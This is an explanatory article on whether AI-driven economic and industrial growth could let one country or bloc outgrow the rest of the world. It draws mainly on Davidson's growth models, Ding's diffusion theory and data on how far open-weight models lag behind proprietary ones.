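# Decisive advantage through AI-driven economic and industrial growth

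## What it means to win dominance through growth

A country would win dominance through growth if advanced artificial intelligence made its economy, industry and science grow so much faster than those of other countries that it became far more powerful than all of them. It would build more of everything that makes a country powerful, from power plants and factories to ships, drones and laboratories, until its rivals could no longer compete, and it would not need a single war-winning weapon to do so. Economists, strategists and AI researchers disagree about whether this could happen. Most of their debate concerns the United States and China, and they usually call the country or bloc ahead in AI the leader and the rival behind it the follower.

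### AGI, the two explosions and explosive growth

The argument starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) defines as AI able to do the work humans can do at a competitive cost. Cost matters because a machine that did an engineer's job for ten times an engineer's salary would change little. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND Corporation report, cites a definition by the economists Korinek and Suh that omits cost and counts AI as AGI if it can perform every task humans can perform. Superintelligence is a stronger notion, which *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks".

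Most definitions of AGI concern mental work, but industrial growth also requires physical work. Binder argues that a system able to do every remote job would already have mastered real-time control and spatial reasoning, and so could operate machinery. People have done skilled physical work through remotely controlled machines since the late 1940s, when operators began using them to handle radioactive material. The method stayed rare because each machine still needed a human operator.

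An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems research better algorithms, which make the systems more capable or cheaper to run, and the improved systems do more research. If doubling the research effort more than doubles software efficiency, each round comes faster than the last. If efficiency less than doubles, progress slows down again. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* reports estimates of past returns that may be below this threshold but have a good chance of being above it. It also cites a March 2025 estimate by Tom Davidson, of the research institute Forethought, that the loop would most likely compress three years of AI progress into one year, and possibly as many as ten.

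An industrial explosion is a feedback loop in which automated factories and robots build more factories and robots. Today, the need for human labor prevents this loop. Binder points out that extra factories are of little use without workers to staff them, so people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and most investment replaces worn-out equipment. If factories could also build their own workers, far more output could go back into building capacity, and growth would compound. Binder estimates that a fully automated economy using 2017 American production methods could double its physical output roughly every year. He assumes no new science and no intelligence explosion, so an industrial explosion could happen without one. Each would speed up the other, though, because better AI could design better robots and more factories could make more chips.

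Doubling time is how long output, or the stock of machines, takes to double. At a constant yearly growth rate *g* it equals ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*), which gives about 23 years at 3 percent growth and 2.6 years at 30 percent. Writers on AI and growth commonly call growth explosive when output rises by about 30 percent a year or more, roughly ten times the recent pace of the world economy. Growth is exponential when the doubling time stays the same and superexponential when it keeps shrinking. Binder measures physical output rather than gross domestic product (GDP) because the price of goods would collapse once machines made more machines. A country's GDP would then be a poor guide to how many drones or power plants it could build.

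### Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage

Writers measure such leads against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's concept of a decisive strategic advantage. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he says an actor has one when it holds technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". He asked whether a single AI project could get far enough ahead to dictate the future. According to Katja Grace's summary in *Superintelligence 7* (2014), the answer depends on the gap between the leading project and the next. That gap ranges from a few months to a few years in Bostrom's historical examples. A gap of that size would matter little if AI improved slowly, but if progress accelerated sharply, a project that started just behind the leader could still be far less capable when the leader reached superintelligence.

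A decisive strategic advantage is a position that an actor might or might not use to create what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single global decision-making agency strong enough to solve all major coordination problems. According to the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be a much higher bar than the threat of destruction. North Korea, for example, can threaten terrible destruction with its nuclear weapons but does not dominate other countries.

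A country would need a much smaller jump in output than a single project to become dominant. In a guest note to Grace's summary, the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need a roughly 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. The United States already produces about a quarter of world output, so it would outproduce everyone else combined if its output slightly more than tripled while theirs stayed the same. Davidson makes the argument for countries in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), and notes that a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage this way without aggression.

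### Military, technological and economic leads

People who talk about winning the AI race often conflate several ways of being ahead. RAND (2026) compares the race to a pentathlon, in which developing AGI, drawing military power from AI and adopting AI across the economy are separate events. It helps to distinguish kinds of lead in the same way.

A military lead is the ability to defeat a rival's forces now, or credibly threaten to, and so dictate terms. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the Gulf War. A decisive advantage is harder to gain over a nuclear power. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) says that such an advantage must undermine the rival's ability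 to threaten nuclear retaliation. A military lead depends on the forces a country has in the field and how well it uses them, so the side with the larger economy doesn't always have it. Germany overran France in six weeks in 1940, although Britain and France together had greater economic resources.

A technological lead means having better designs. Its holder can make things that nobody else can, and can refuse to sell them. The Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the most advanced computer chips, and Davidson remarks that if the United States cut off trade, it would have to rediscover ASML's progress before it could produce more chips. The Netherlands has this lead even though it is neither a great military power nor one of the largest economies. A technological lead is limited, however, because a design gives no advantage until someone builds it in quantity, and others may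 copy it.

An economic lead here means producing far more of everything than rivals do. A country with such a lead can replace its losses in a long war, outspend rivals on research and pay for other countries' friendship. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who proposes that democracies share the benefits of powerful AI with countries that support their coalition. But the leading country cannot disarm anybody, at least until it has turned its output into military forces. In the late 1930s, for example, the United States had the world's largest economy but a smaller army than several European states.

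An economic lead can also outlast a technological one. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that appeared to match the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. Sytsma argues in a summary of his work, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, that such efficiency gains can close a gap in capability without closing the gap in data centers or in how widely firms use AI. Two countries with equally good models could therefore still grow further apart in income. Sytsma adds that his economic model covers income and not military power, so anyone arguing that growth leads to dominance still has to show how higher income becomes military power.

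### The superweapon and the general-purpose technology

People who hold the superweapon framing expect the first state to build AGI to gain a sudden, war-winning capability. On this view, AI progress has a finish line, and a lead of months could be decisive. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists the capabilities they anticipate, including cyberattacks that could completely disable a rival's means of retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues warn of a "strategic monopoly" whose holder could reshape world affairs on its own terms. The natural policy is a crash program, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) recounts that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended one modeled on the Manhattan Project in 2024. But the atomic precedent also suggests that such an advantage may not last. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China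 AI Race* points out that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years.

Those who see AI as a general-purpose technology compare it with electricity, which people use across the whole economy and improved over decades. The gains come from adoption, as firms reorganize their work and buy complementary equipment. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* accordingly urges the United States to prepare for a "diffusion marathon" rather than a sprint to AGI. Diffusion, the spread of a technology to other users, firms and countries through trade, imitation or theft, is why the inventor may not stay ahead. *The Manhattan Trap* concedes that if transformative AI spread as gradually as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, the state that led its development would not necessarily gain a decisive military advantage. Perry World House's *International Security and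 Artificial General Intelligence* expects even AGI to bring real but smaller first-mover advantages on the battlefield than people assume, because opposing militaries adapt.

Proponents of the growth-dominance view agree with the general-purpose camp that AI affects the whole economy, so a country may gain more from using the most AI than from building the best model first. They also agree with the superweapon camp that the outcome may be decisive and hard to reverse. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a small version of this, in which AI systems could give their developer a large economic advantage just by replacing human workers, with no further rise in capability. The developer might then convert that advantage into stable control. Sytsma calls the general condition decisive economic advantage, a state of competition in which feedback widens an economic lead until the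 follower cannot restore balance.

Growth takes time to produce dominance, whereas a superweapon would work at once. The delay doesn't matter in the case of electricity, because nobody expects it to make anyone dominant. But if AI-driven growth is supposed to bring dominance, a follower can use the delay to copy the leader, arm itself or interfere, so the view is more plausible the faster the growth is.

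### What a two-year head start is worth

Suppose two countries of equal size follow the same growth path, but the leader starts two years before the follower. At 3 percent annual growth, the leader's output is about 6 percent higher than the follower's (1.03 × 1.03 ≈ 1.06), a gap that would worry few strategists. If output doubles every year, the leader has 2 × 2 = 4 times the follower's output. In general, a head start of *h* years multiplies relative output by 2^(*h*/*T*), where *T* is the doubling time in years.

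| Growth path | Doubling time | Leader's output as a multiple of the follower's, with a two-year head start |
|---|---|---|
| 3 percent a year | about 23 years | 1.06 |
| 30 percent a year | about 2.6 years | 1.7 |
| 41 percent a year | 2 years | 2 |
| 100 percent a year | 1 year | 4 |

Starting size still matters. If industry doubles every year, a follower that began with four times the leader's industrial base would exactly cancel a two-year head start. At 3 percent annual growth, a 6 percent larger base would be enough. Inherited stocks, such as old ships and tanks, matter much less, because after many years of yearly doubling, three-quarters of everything a country has ever produced is less than two years old.

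While both countries keep doubling every year, the leader's advantage stays fourfold, even though the absolute gap also doubles each year. For the ratio to widen, growth must be superexponential, as Davidson assumes, or the leader must hold the follower back. The fourfold figure also applies only to an automated economy already growing at full speed. In Binder's own simulation, the build-out begins slowly because few robots exist at the start and the machine tools to make them are scarce. Electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. On that schedule, after six years a leader would generate about four times as much electricity as at the start, and a follower two years behind would generate about twice as much. The leader would then have a twofold advantage, and it would have had a smaller one earlier in the build-out.

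Proponents of the growth-dominance view think such leads could grow or become lasting dominance. Others think that growth spreads and leads fade, because rivals can invest, imitate and buy what the leader has invented. A third group thinks nuclear weapons limit the power that growth can bring, since a country whose nuclear forces can survive an attack and retaliate may deter a rival many times richer. The three groups disagree about how fast an automated economy could grow, whether an early lead widens or closes, and what the Industrial Revolution and past industrial wars show about both questions. They also disagree about how wealth becomes military and political power, and about whether a follower would see the surge coming and respond in time. The follower might respond by peacefully imitating the leader, but its response could also be violent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of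 an AI Race* notes that analysts since Thucydides have counted uneven growth among the causes of war.

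## The case that an AI leader could outgrow the world

The view that an AI leader could outgrow the world developed from a debate about whether a single AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even if AI improved gradually. Aschenbrenner later applied similar reasoning to countries and added automated industry to the argument. Davidson modeled how one country could come to outproduce all the others.

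### Early versions of the view

*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that one project could get far enough ahead to dominate even if AI arrives gradually. Some people who expected a gradual arrival had thought this impossible, because rivals would stay close behind and combine against the leader. Kokotajlo assumed that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed, and put the chance that one project would gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30 percent or more. In his view, at several points in the past 300 years the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If progress ran 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of about four months to three years would be worth as much as a 30-year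 lead had been.

He later found a mistake in this argument. When everyone innovates ten times faster, a project needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay three years ahead. If it makes only a tenth of the discoveries it uses and takes the rest from public research, its lead in years shrinks as innovation speeds up everywhere. To keep its lead, a project must produce a large share of the world's progress itself, which is easier for a big country than for a company.

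In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, another chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to solve robotics and set off an "industrial and economic explosion", with growth of 30 percent a year or more. He concedes that regulation and public resistance would slow it down, and that robots might add a few years' delay, but he thinks competition could force governments to remove barriers to military production. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, he writes that within a decade at most, the GDP of the leaders would "trounce those behind", and their robot factories could build millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones.

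Whether an AI leader could outgrow the world depends on how fast the followers grow. Ten years of 30 percent growth multiplies output almost 14-fold, and ten years of 3 percent growth multiplies it 1.3-fold, so a leader that started at the same size as the followers would end up about ten times as large. But if the followers were on the same 30 percent growth path, two years behind, the leader would be only 1.7 times as large. Aschenbrenner does not model why the gap would keep widening, but Davidson does in his August 2025 essay for Forethought.

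### Why AGI could make growth accelerate

With AGI and capable robots, a country could invest its output in machines that do people's work, so a shortage of workers would no longer limit what extra investment could produce. These machines would increase output, which the country could then invest in more machines.

This loop alone would make growth fast but not accelerating. A country that doubled both its machines and its robot workforce would double its output, but its growth rate would stay the same. Growth accelerates if some of the extra labor goes into research, because better technology raises what every machine and robot can produce. Davidson therefore combines the new loop with the feedback loops that economies already have. A technical note from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, adds that the feedback between machines and output could in principle produce a large takeoff,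 but that its size depends on investment, depreciation and the supply of land, energy and materials.

Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes their view largely to "weak links", the parts of production that AI does not speed up and that come to limit everything else.

### How a lead widens under hyperbolic growth

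Davidson begins with countries that neither trade nor copy each other's technology. The output of each country follows the same equation:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k·Y0·t)

Here Y0 is the country's starting output, *t* is the time in years, and *k* is a constant for the strength of the feedback. The growth rate equals *k* times current output, so a country with twice the output has twice the growth rate. This is called hyperbolic growth. The table shows a leader that starts with an output of 2 and a follower that starts with 1, when *k* is 0.02.

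| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio | Ratio if both grew exponentially at the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 1.25 | 2.7 | 2 |
| 20 | 10 | 1.7 | 6 | 2 |
| 24 | 50 | 1.9 | 26 | 2 |

The leader starts out growing at 4 percent a year and the follower at 2 percent. By year 24 the leader is growing at 100 percent a year, and the follower is still below 4 percent. In year 25 the leader's output becomes infinite, while the follower's has only doubled. No real economy can produce infinite output, so the equation can hold only until physical limits slow the leader. If the leader stopped growing in year 20, its output would peak at 6 times the follower's, and if it stopped in year 24, at 26 times.

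Both countries are on the same path, with the follower always 25 years behind, but each year of lead means a larger gap in output as growth speeds up. Davidson makes a similar calculation for a leader with 50 percent more output than its rival, which at today's 3 percent growth is a lead of about 14 years. If output came to double every two years, the same 14-year lead would amount to seven doublings, and the leader would produce 128 times as much as the follower, or more than 99 percent of their combined output.

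To get that far ahead, however, the leader has to keep doubling its output every two years for 14 years. A leader that had only just reached that pace would have a much smaller advantage, because it would have built most of its lead during years of slower growth. In the table's example, the leader is only about ten times the follower's size when it first reaches a two-year doubling time. Davidson thinks growth could eventually become much faster, with cognitive labor and physical infrastructure doubling in weeks, in which case a shorter period would be enough.

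A leader might also become dominant with much less than 99 percent of output. In a January 2026 Forethought podcast, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher William MacAskill discuss why having twice a rival's GDP could mean a 30-year technological lead.

### Trade and the threshold of half of world output

When countries trade, the size of each country matters less than the size of its trading bloc. If the United States, which produces a quarter of world output, stopped trading while all other countries kept trading with each other, they would outgrow it under Davidson's equation because their combined economy would be three times as large. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world without trading with it.

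Davidson doubts that a country with less than half of world output could increase its share by trading only on terms that raise it. A country whose share would shrink toward zero without trade cannot credibly threaten to stop trading, and its partners could insist on dividing the gains so that everyone's share stays the same. He notes that the United States has not gained a majority of world output through trade in the past hundred years.

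Davidson suggests two ways to pass half of world output. A single country might do it through its lead in AI, or the United States and its allies could act together, since by his count they already produce more than half. For the first route, he estimates that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900. If the ratio of American output to everyone else's rose eightfold, the United States would produce about 72 percent of the world's output. The same rise would give China two-thirds.

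The alliance is only just above the threshold. His rounded figures are 25 percent for the United States, 15 for the European Union, 4 for Japan, 3 for the United Kingdom, 2 for Canada and 1.5 for Australia, a total of 50.5 percent. Adding South Korea and Taiwan would widen the margin slightly. Under his equation, if a bloc has share *a* and the rest of the world has share *b*, the bloc must multiply its output by (R − 1)·*b*/(*a* − *b*) to become R times as large as the rest. This multiple rises as the gap between *a* and *b* shrinks, so a narrow majority is much less useful than a wide one.

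| Bloc's starting share of world output | Growth in its own output before it produces two-thirds of the total | Growth in its own output before it produces 99 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 50.5 percent | about 50-fold | about 4,900-fold |
| 60 percent | 2-fold | about 200-fold |
| 72 percent | none needed | about 60-fold |

An alliance starting at 50.5 percent would need about 12 doublings to reach 99 percent, which may be more growth than the Earth can support. Davidson's answer to the trade objection is therefore convincing for a country or bloc with a clear majority, but today's alliance would first have to use its lead in AI to increase its share. Davidson assumes that the countries outside the alliance would trade freely with each other. If they did not, the alliance would need a smaller starting share. It could need a larger one if industrial capacity matters more than GDP, because China's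 share of world manufacturing is larger than its share of world GDP.

### Dependence on foreign supply chains

The equation treats output as a single quantity, but an economy needs many different things, from roads to chipmaking machines, and no country makes all of them. Advanced chips, for example, are made in steps by companies in many countries. A leader that cut off trade would have to recreate the steps done abroad, and its output would fall in the meantime.

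Davidson replies that a leader might accept the loss. Suppose the United States produced more than half of world output, then suddenly stopped trading, and output everywhere fell by two thirds. The United States would still produce more than half of what was left and could go on to outgrow the rest of the world. It could also decouple gradually, which Davidson considers especially plausible. It would replace foreign suppliers one at a time, so its output would grow more slowly for a while but never fall. Or it could threaten to stop trading in order to negotiate terms that let it keep both the trade and its path to dominance.

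Fast growth would shorten the recovery from a sudden break. An economy that doubled every year would recover from a threefold fall in about 19 months, and one that doubled every week would recover in under two weeks. But the leader stays ahead after a break only if output in the rest of the world falls by about the same proportion. Suppose the leader had 60 percent of world output and its output fell to a third, while output elsewhere fell only to two-thirds. The leader would then have 43 percent, which is below the threshold, though a leader that started with 72 percent would still have 56 percent.

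Gradual decoupling avoids most of this risk, but it gives other countries time to build replacements for what the leader supplies. An alliance would have less to replace than the United States alone, because it could include many of the countries that supply the chip industry. Davidson's reply is therefore stronger for a broad alliance, or for a country far above half of world output, than for a country just above half.

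### The precedent for later breakaways

Outgrowing the world might also set a dangerous precedent. Davidson imagines 100 people who each control an equal share of output. If 51 of them formed a trading bloc and outgrew the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might prefer an arrangement in which no group outgrows the rest. Countries in an alliance could have the same worry about each other.

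Davidson gives several reasons why the worry might not stop them. Groups do take such risks. People stage coups, for example, even though a coup makes later coups more likely. Members of an alliance could share an ideology, such as democracy, that no smaller faction could use to justify excluding the others. They might also use AI to commit credibly to never splitting. And if a single country outgrew the world, its government could prevent part of its economy from breaking away. Davidson finds shared ideology and government control the most convincing.

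Government control solves the problem for a single country, but no single country produces close to half of world output today. The alliance produces 50.5% of it and has no government above its members. The United States accounts for about 25 of those 50.5 percentage points, so a small further rise in its share would give it most of the alliance's output and put it in a position to outgrow its partners. Davidson told Gultasli, in *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, that the United States might come to control the most powerful AI systems almost alone.

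The partners would then depend on American goodwill, which might not last. MacAskill warns in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* that even democratic countries could become autocratic once they no longer need human labor for their economies or armies. Allies who expected this might refuse to join, or might first demand a share of control over the AI systems.

### Unclaimed resources

Davidson's other route to dominance is to seize resources that nobody yet owns. They include the high seas, but the largest by far are in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that could harness all the sun's energy might increase its output a billionfold, if it did not run out of raw materials.

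Taking the solar system's resources would make a country more dominant only if its share of them exceeded its share of world output. If a country with 60 percent of world output took 60 percent of those resources and others took the rest, everyone would become far richer but the country's share of output would stay at 60 percent. Rivals would have good reason to resist a larger claim, although Davidson suggests the leader might reassure them by credibly promising to respect their sovereignty.

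The leader might also benefit from reaching space first. A 2026 Forethought podcast discusses possible advantages such as claiming scarce orbital slots, having more chances to improve designs, and using material that doesn't have to be launched from Earth. A commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* thinks the difficulty of sending power and data over planetary distances counts against permanent dominance by one actor. Davidson leaves the question open.

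Even if every country took space resources only in proportion to its output, those resources could make permanent an advantage first gained on Earth. Suppose a leader reached 90 percent of world output because its technology was far ahead. Its share would normally fall once it approached the limits of technology, because its growth would slow and other countries would catch up. But if it had already taken 90 percent of the solar system's resources, countries that later matched its technology would still have only a tenth of the energy and materials.

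Davidson says that a country could outgrow the world without breaking any international norms, but that claim is harder to defend if the growth relies on resources in space. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim the Moon or other celestial bodies as national territory, though governments disagree about how it applies to mining. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends starting early on a legal framework for property claims in space.

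### Who might make the effort

Davidson is most convinced by the objection that other countries would copy the leader's technology. He therefore concludes that a country could outgrow the world only through a deliberate, well-coordinated effort. American companies, for example, would compete to sell AI services and robots abroad. Each sale would make the United States richer but also help foreign firms learn to make the technology themselves. A government that wanted a larger share of future world output would have to ban many of these sales and accept lower output in the meantime. Davidson points out that the United States is not coordinated in this way, and that many Americans would dislike shutting out other democracies and making the whole world poorer.

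He thinks the United States and its allies are the most likely to try this, acting together to outgrow authoritarian countries for ideological or national security reasons. They have already taken a step by restricting exports of AI chips, and they could also restrict access to AGI. A bloc led by China could do the same if China took the lead in AI. China might not even need that lead. Davidson and MacAskill discuss in their Forethought podcast whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to AGI and still win the race to industrial dominance. A small group that seized power in the United States could also try to outgrow the world. If obedient AI systems ran the government and much of the economy, the group could block trade without persuading officials or companies.

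A company would be easier to coordinate than a country, but it would start much smaller. Davidson imagines an AI company with a monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion worth of factories, robots and other physical capital, when the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If its capital doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion when its monopoly ended nine months later. If its capital doubled once a year, the pace Davidson expects soon after AGI, it would have only about $1.7 trillion by then. He considers it plausible but unlikely that a company could outgrow the world, partly because its government would have strong security reasons to intervene. He later judged it more likely, because the company might already have gone through an intelligence explosion and could use its more capable AI to build faster-replicating machines.

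Several people who take this possibility seriously want to prevent it. MacAskill argues for stopping any single country from becoming hegemonic, perhaps by developing AGI in a multilateral project. Kokotajlo and his colleagues have proposed a verified agreement between the United States and China that would ban runaway intelligence explosions. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the agreement would still let the economy roughly double every year.

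Davidson is unsure whether even a determined American-led alliance could produce more than 90 percent of world output, because he does not know how fast technology would spread after AGI or how much effort it would take to stop that spread.

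## The case that AI growth spreads and leads fade

Many people doubt that AI will leave one country far ahead because technology spreads, which is the objection Davidson found hardest to answer. AI makes a country rich only if millions of offices and factories use it, and such wide use gives rivals more chances to copy it than they would have with a weapon kept in a guarded laboratory. Firms also take years to change how they work, so followers may start to gain from AI before the leader's firms have finished adapting.

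### Ding's theory of how great powers rise

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* that technological revolutions raised some great powers above others because those countries were better than their rivals at spreading a general-purpose technology through their whole economies. The usual explanation, the leading-sector theory, is that a country rises by dominating innovation in a few fast-growing industries, such as chemicals or electronics. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, he says that electric vehicles are not a general-purpose technology, because advances in AI are transforming the electric vehicle industry but not the other way around.

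A small productivity gain across many industries can raise total output more than a large gain in one. If an industry that makes up 5 percent of the economy doubles its output with the same workers and equipment, total output rises by 5 percent. A technology that made industries covering 80 percent of the economy 10 percent more productive would raise total output by 8 percent.

To get that broad gain, firms need engineers who can adapt the technology to their own work. Ding therefore puts most weight on what he calls skill infrastructure, the education and training that produce large numbers of ordinary engineers. In Britain during the First Industrial Revolution, this included night lectures at mechanics' institutes. The United States later overtook Britain by spreading machine tools across its industries, although Germany had more famous chemists. In the 1980s Japan led in semiconductors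 and consumer electronics, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. Japanese productivity growth kept pace with America's in the industries that made information technology, but fell far behind in those that used it heavily.

These gains took decades. *Engines of Power* (2021) describes how factories got the main productivity benefits of electricity only after they had replaced their whole system of power distribution with a separate motor for each machine.

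Ding concludes that no country can easily monopolize a technology this broad, and he criticizes American controls on chip exports as an attempt to do so. But he doesn't claim that all leads fade. The United States pulled ahead of Britain, and he thinks it is now better placed than China to spread AI, a view he also defends in an interview with The Wire China. His theory counts against dominance by the first country to build AGI, but under it the country that uses AI best could still pull ahead, perhaps by a long way.

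Several scholars assess the theory in a review roundtable, *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025). Daniel Drezner objects that it explains the past but offers little help in recognizing a general-purpose technology in advance. Ding replies that researchers can look for early signs in patents, such as how many fields use a technology's vocabulary. David Kang thinks Japan failed to overtake the United States mainly because it had far fewer people, in which case its slow adoption of computers would explain little. Ding answers that Japan's total output reached 71 percent of America's, a higher share than China's 65 percent today.

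Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether AI might be an exception, because it replaces workers and so could drive its own spread. Ding's published response does not address this question, although it matters most for AGI. Electricity spread slowly because people had to learn to use it and then rebuild their factories around it. An AI that could do an engineer's job might do much of that work itself, and a country would then need fewer trained people.

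### How followers copy

Followers usually have an easier task than the leader because they can copy discoveries instead of making them. Forethought points to Japan and China, which grew much faster than the United States for part of the 20th century by adopting technology that already existed.

Sometimes a hint is enough to help a follower catch up. When OpenAI announced its o1 model in 2024, it published a graph showing that the model performed better when it used more computing power to answer a question. Davidson thinks that even this graph made it much easier to reproduce similar systems. DeepSeek then built R1 by copying and improving American training techniques.

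A country that imports a robot can take it apart to see how it works, and Davidson considers it unrealistic to stop a rival from obtaining even one chip, phone or robot. Foreign investment passes on skills that are hard to learn from a finished product, since a company that builds a factory abroad has to train local engineers and suppliers. Spies and hackers can steal what a company refuses to sell. A trained AI model is especially exposed to theft because it is a set of computer files, and a thief who copied them would have the whole model without paying to train it.

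Followers in AI can also use a newer method called distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on a strong "teacher" model's answers to questions or work on tasks. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found that distillation had moved from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples to improve a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method was attractive because the result of one expensive query could be used repeatedly.

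People disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. Distillation is better suited to following a leader closely than to overtaking it. It cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities, and the Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying on it too much could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

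Prominent American developers, in turn, are building products on Chinese open models, according to *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026).

### Why production might settle abroad

Davidson also gives a reason to expect technology to spread even without theft or imitation. A country that led in AGI would have abundant mental labor, but mental labor is worth much more when combined with manual workers, machines and raw materials. Most of these are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by working with foreign factories.

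He imagines an American AI system instructing workers in Germany on how to use their existing machines to build better robots. The robots would be in Germany regardless of who kept most of the gain. If only one American company could offer this service, it might charge a monopoly price and keep most of the gain, but if several competed, the German firms might keep most of it.

Where the first robots are located could determine where later growth happens. Suppose the United States invented the technology but had only a quarter of the first robots, and robots everywhere doubled their numbers each year by building more nearby. After ten years there would be about a thousand times as many robots, and the United States would still have only a quarter of them.

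Davidson thinks American companies might keep other countries from catching up by using their profits to buy much of the world's physical capital, or by instructing their AI systems not to help foreign firms copy the new technology. Owning factories abroad would make the United States richer, but it would give less control than having them at home, because a foreign government could seize them. An American ban on selling AI services abroad could also keep production from moving there, but foreign customers might turn to Chinese competitors.

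### How far behind the followers are

The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese, and the best proprietary models are American, so the lag between them is a rough measure of how fast AI spreads between countries. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the two kinds on a common index of test scores. For each open-weight model, it finds the first day a publicly available proprietary model scored at least as well. On December 3, 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

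The lag has been short for some time. DeepSeek's V3 model nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o in December 2024, about seven months after GPT-4o came out, scoring 94.1 points to GPT-4o's 95.5 in a comparison by the research firm SemiAnalysis. DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind at its release the next month. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, uses a different index and puts the average lag at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

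Followers are further behind in some kinds of work. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Epoch AI tested whether models could reason about photographs of furniture assembly, a skill closer to factory work, and found open-weight models about seven months behind.

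Public tests may understate how far open models lag behind the leaders. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 sets of tests and found a lag of four to six months where the questions were public, but eight to ten months where they were private. Developers may have tuned their models to the public questions, deliberately or not.

These estimates range from about three to ten months. To see how much of an advantage such a lag would give the leader, suppose that a follower's whole economy trailed the leader's by as many months as its models do, and that the two economies had started at the same size and were growing at the same rapid pace.

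| Follower's lag | Leader's output as a multiple of the follower's, if output doubles every year | If output doubles every three months | If output doubles every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.2 | 2 | 8 |
| 7 months | 1.5 | 5 | 128 |
| 10 months | 1.8 | 10 | about 1,000 |

Davidson expects output to double yearly soon after AGI. At that rate, a leader ten months ahead would have less than twice the output of an otherwise equal follower, and a follower that started with twice the industrial base would still be ahead. A lead of a few months would produce dominance only if growth were several times faster, or if the follower's economy lagged much further behind than its AI models did.

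### How slowly AI spreads within an economy

The leader also has to use its own AI, and so far this has taken longer than building the models. A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. The share is above 60 percent among computing and publishing firms. Businesses have adopted AI quickly compared with electricity, but the financial results are weaker. In *The state of AI in 2026*, which the consulting firm McKinsey published in August, the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit was flat at 37 percent.

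The researchers Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Downloads did not rise to match the additional releases. Programmers still had to decide what to build, test it and find people who wanted it. These limits appeared in an industry that should be one of the easiest for AI to transform, since the models already write code well. Economists who expect bottlenecks to hold back growth would predict the same pattern across the whole economy.

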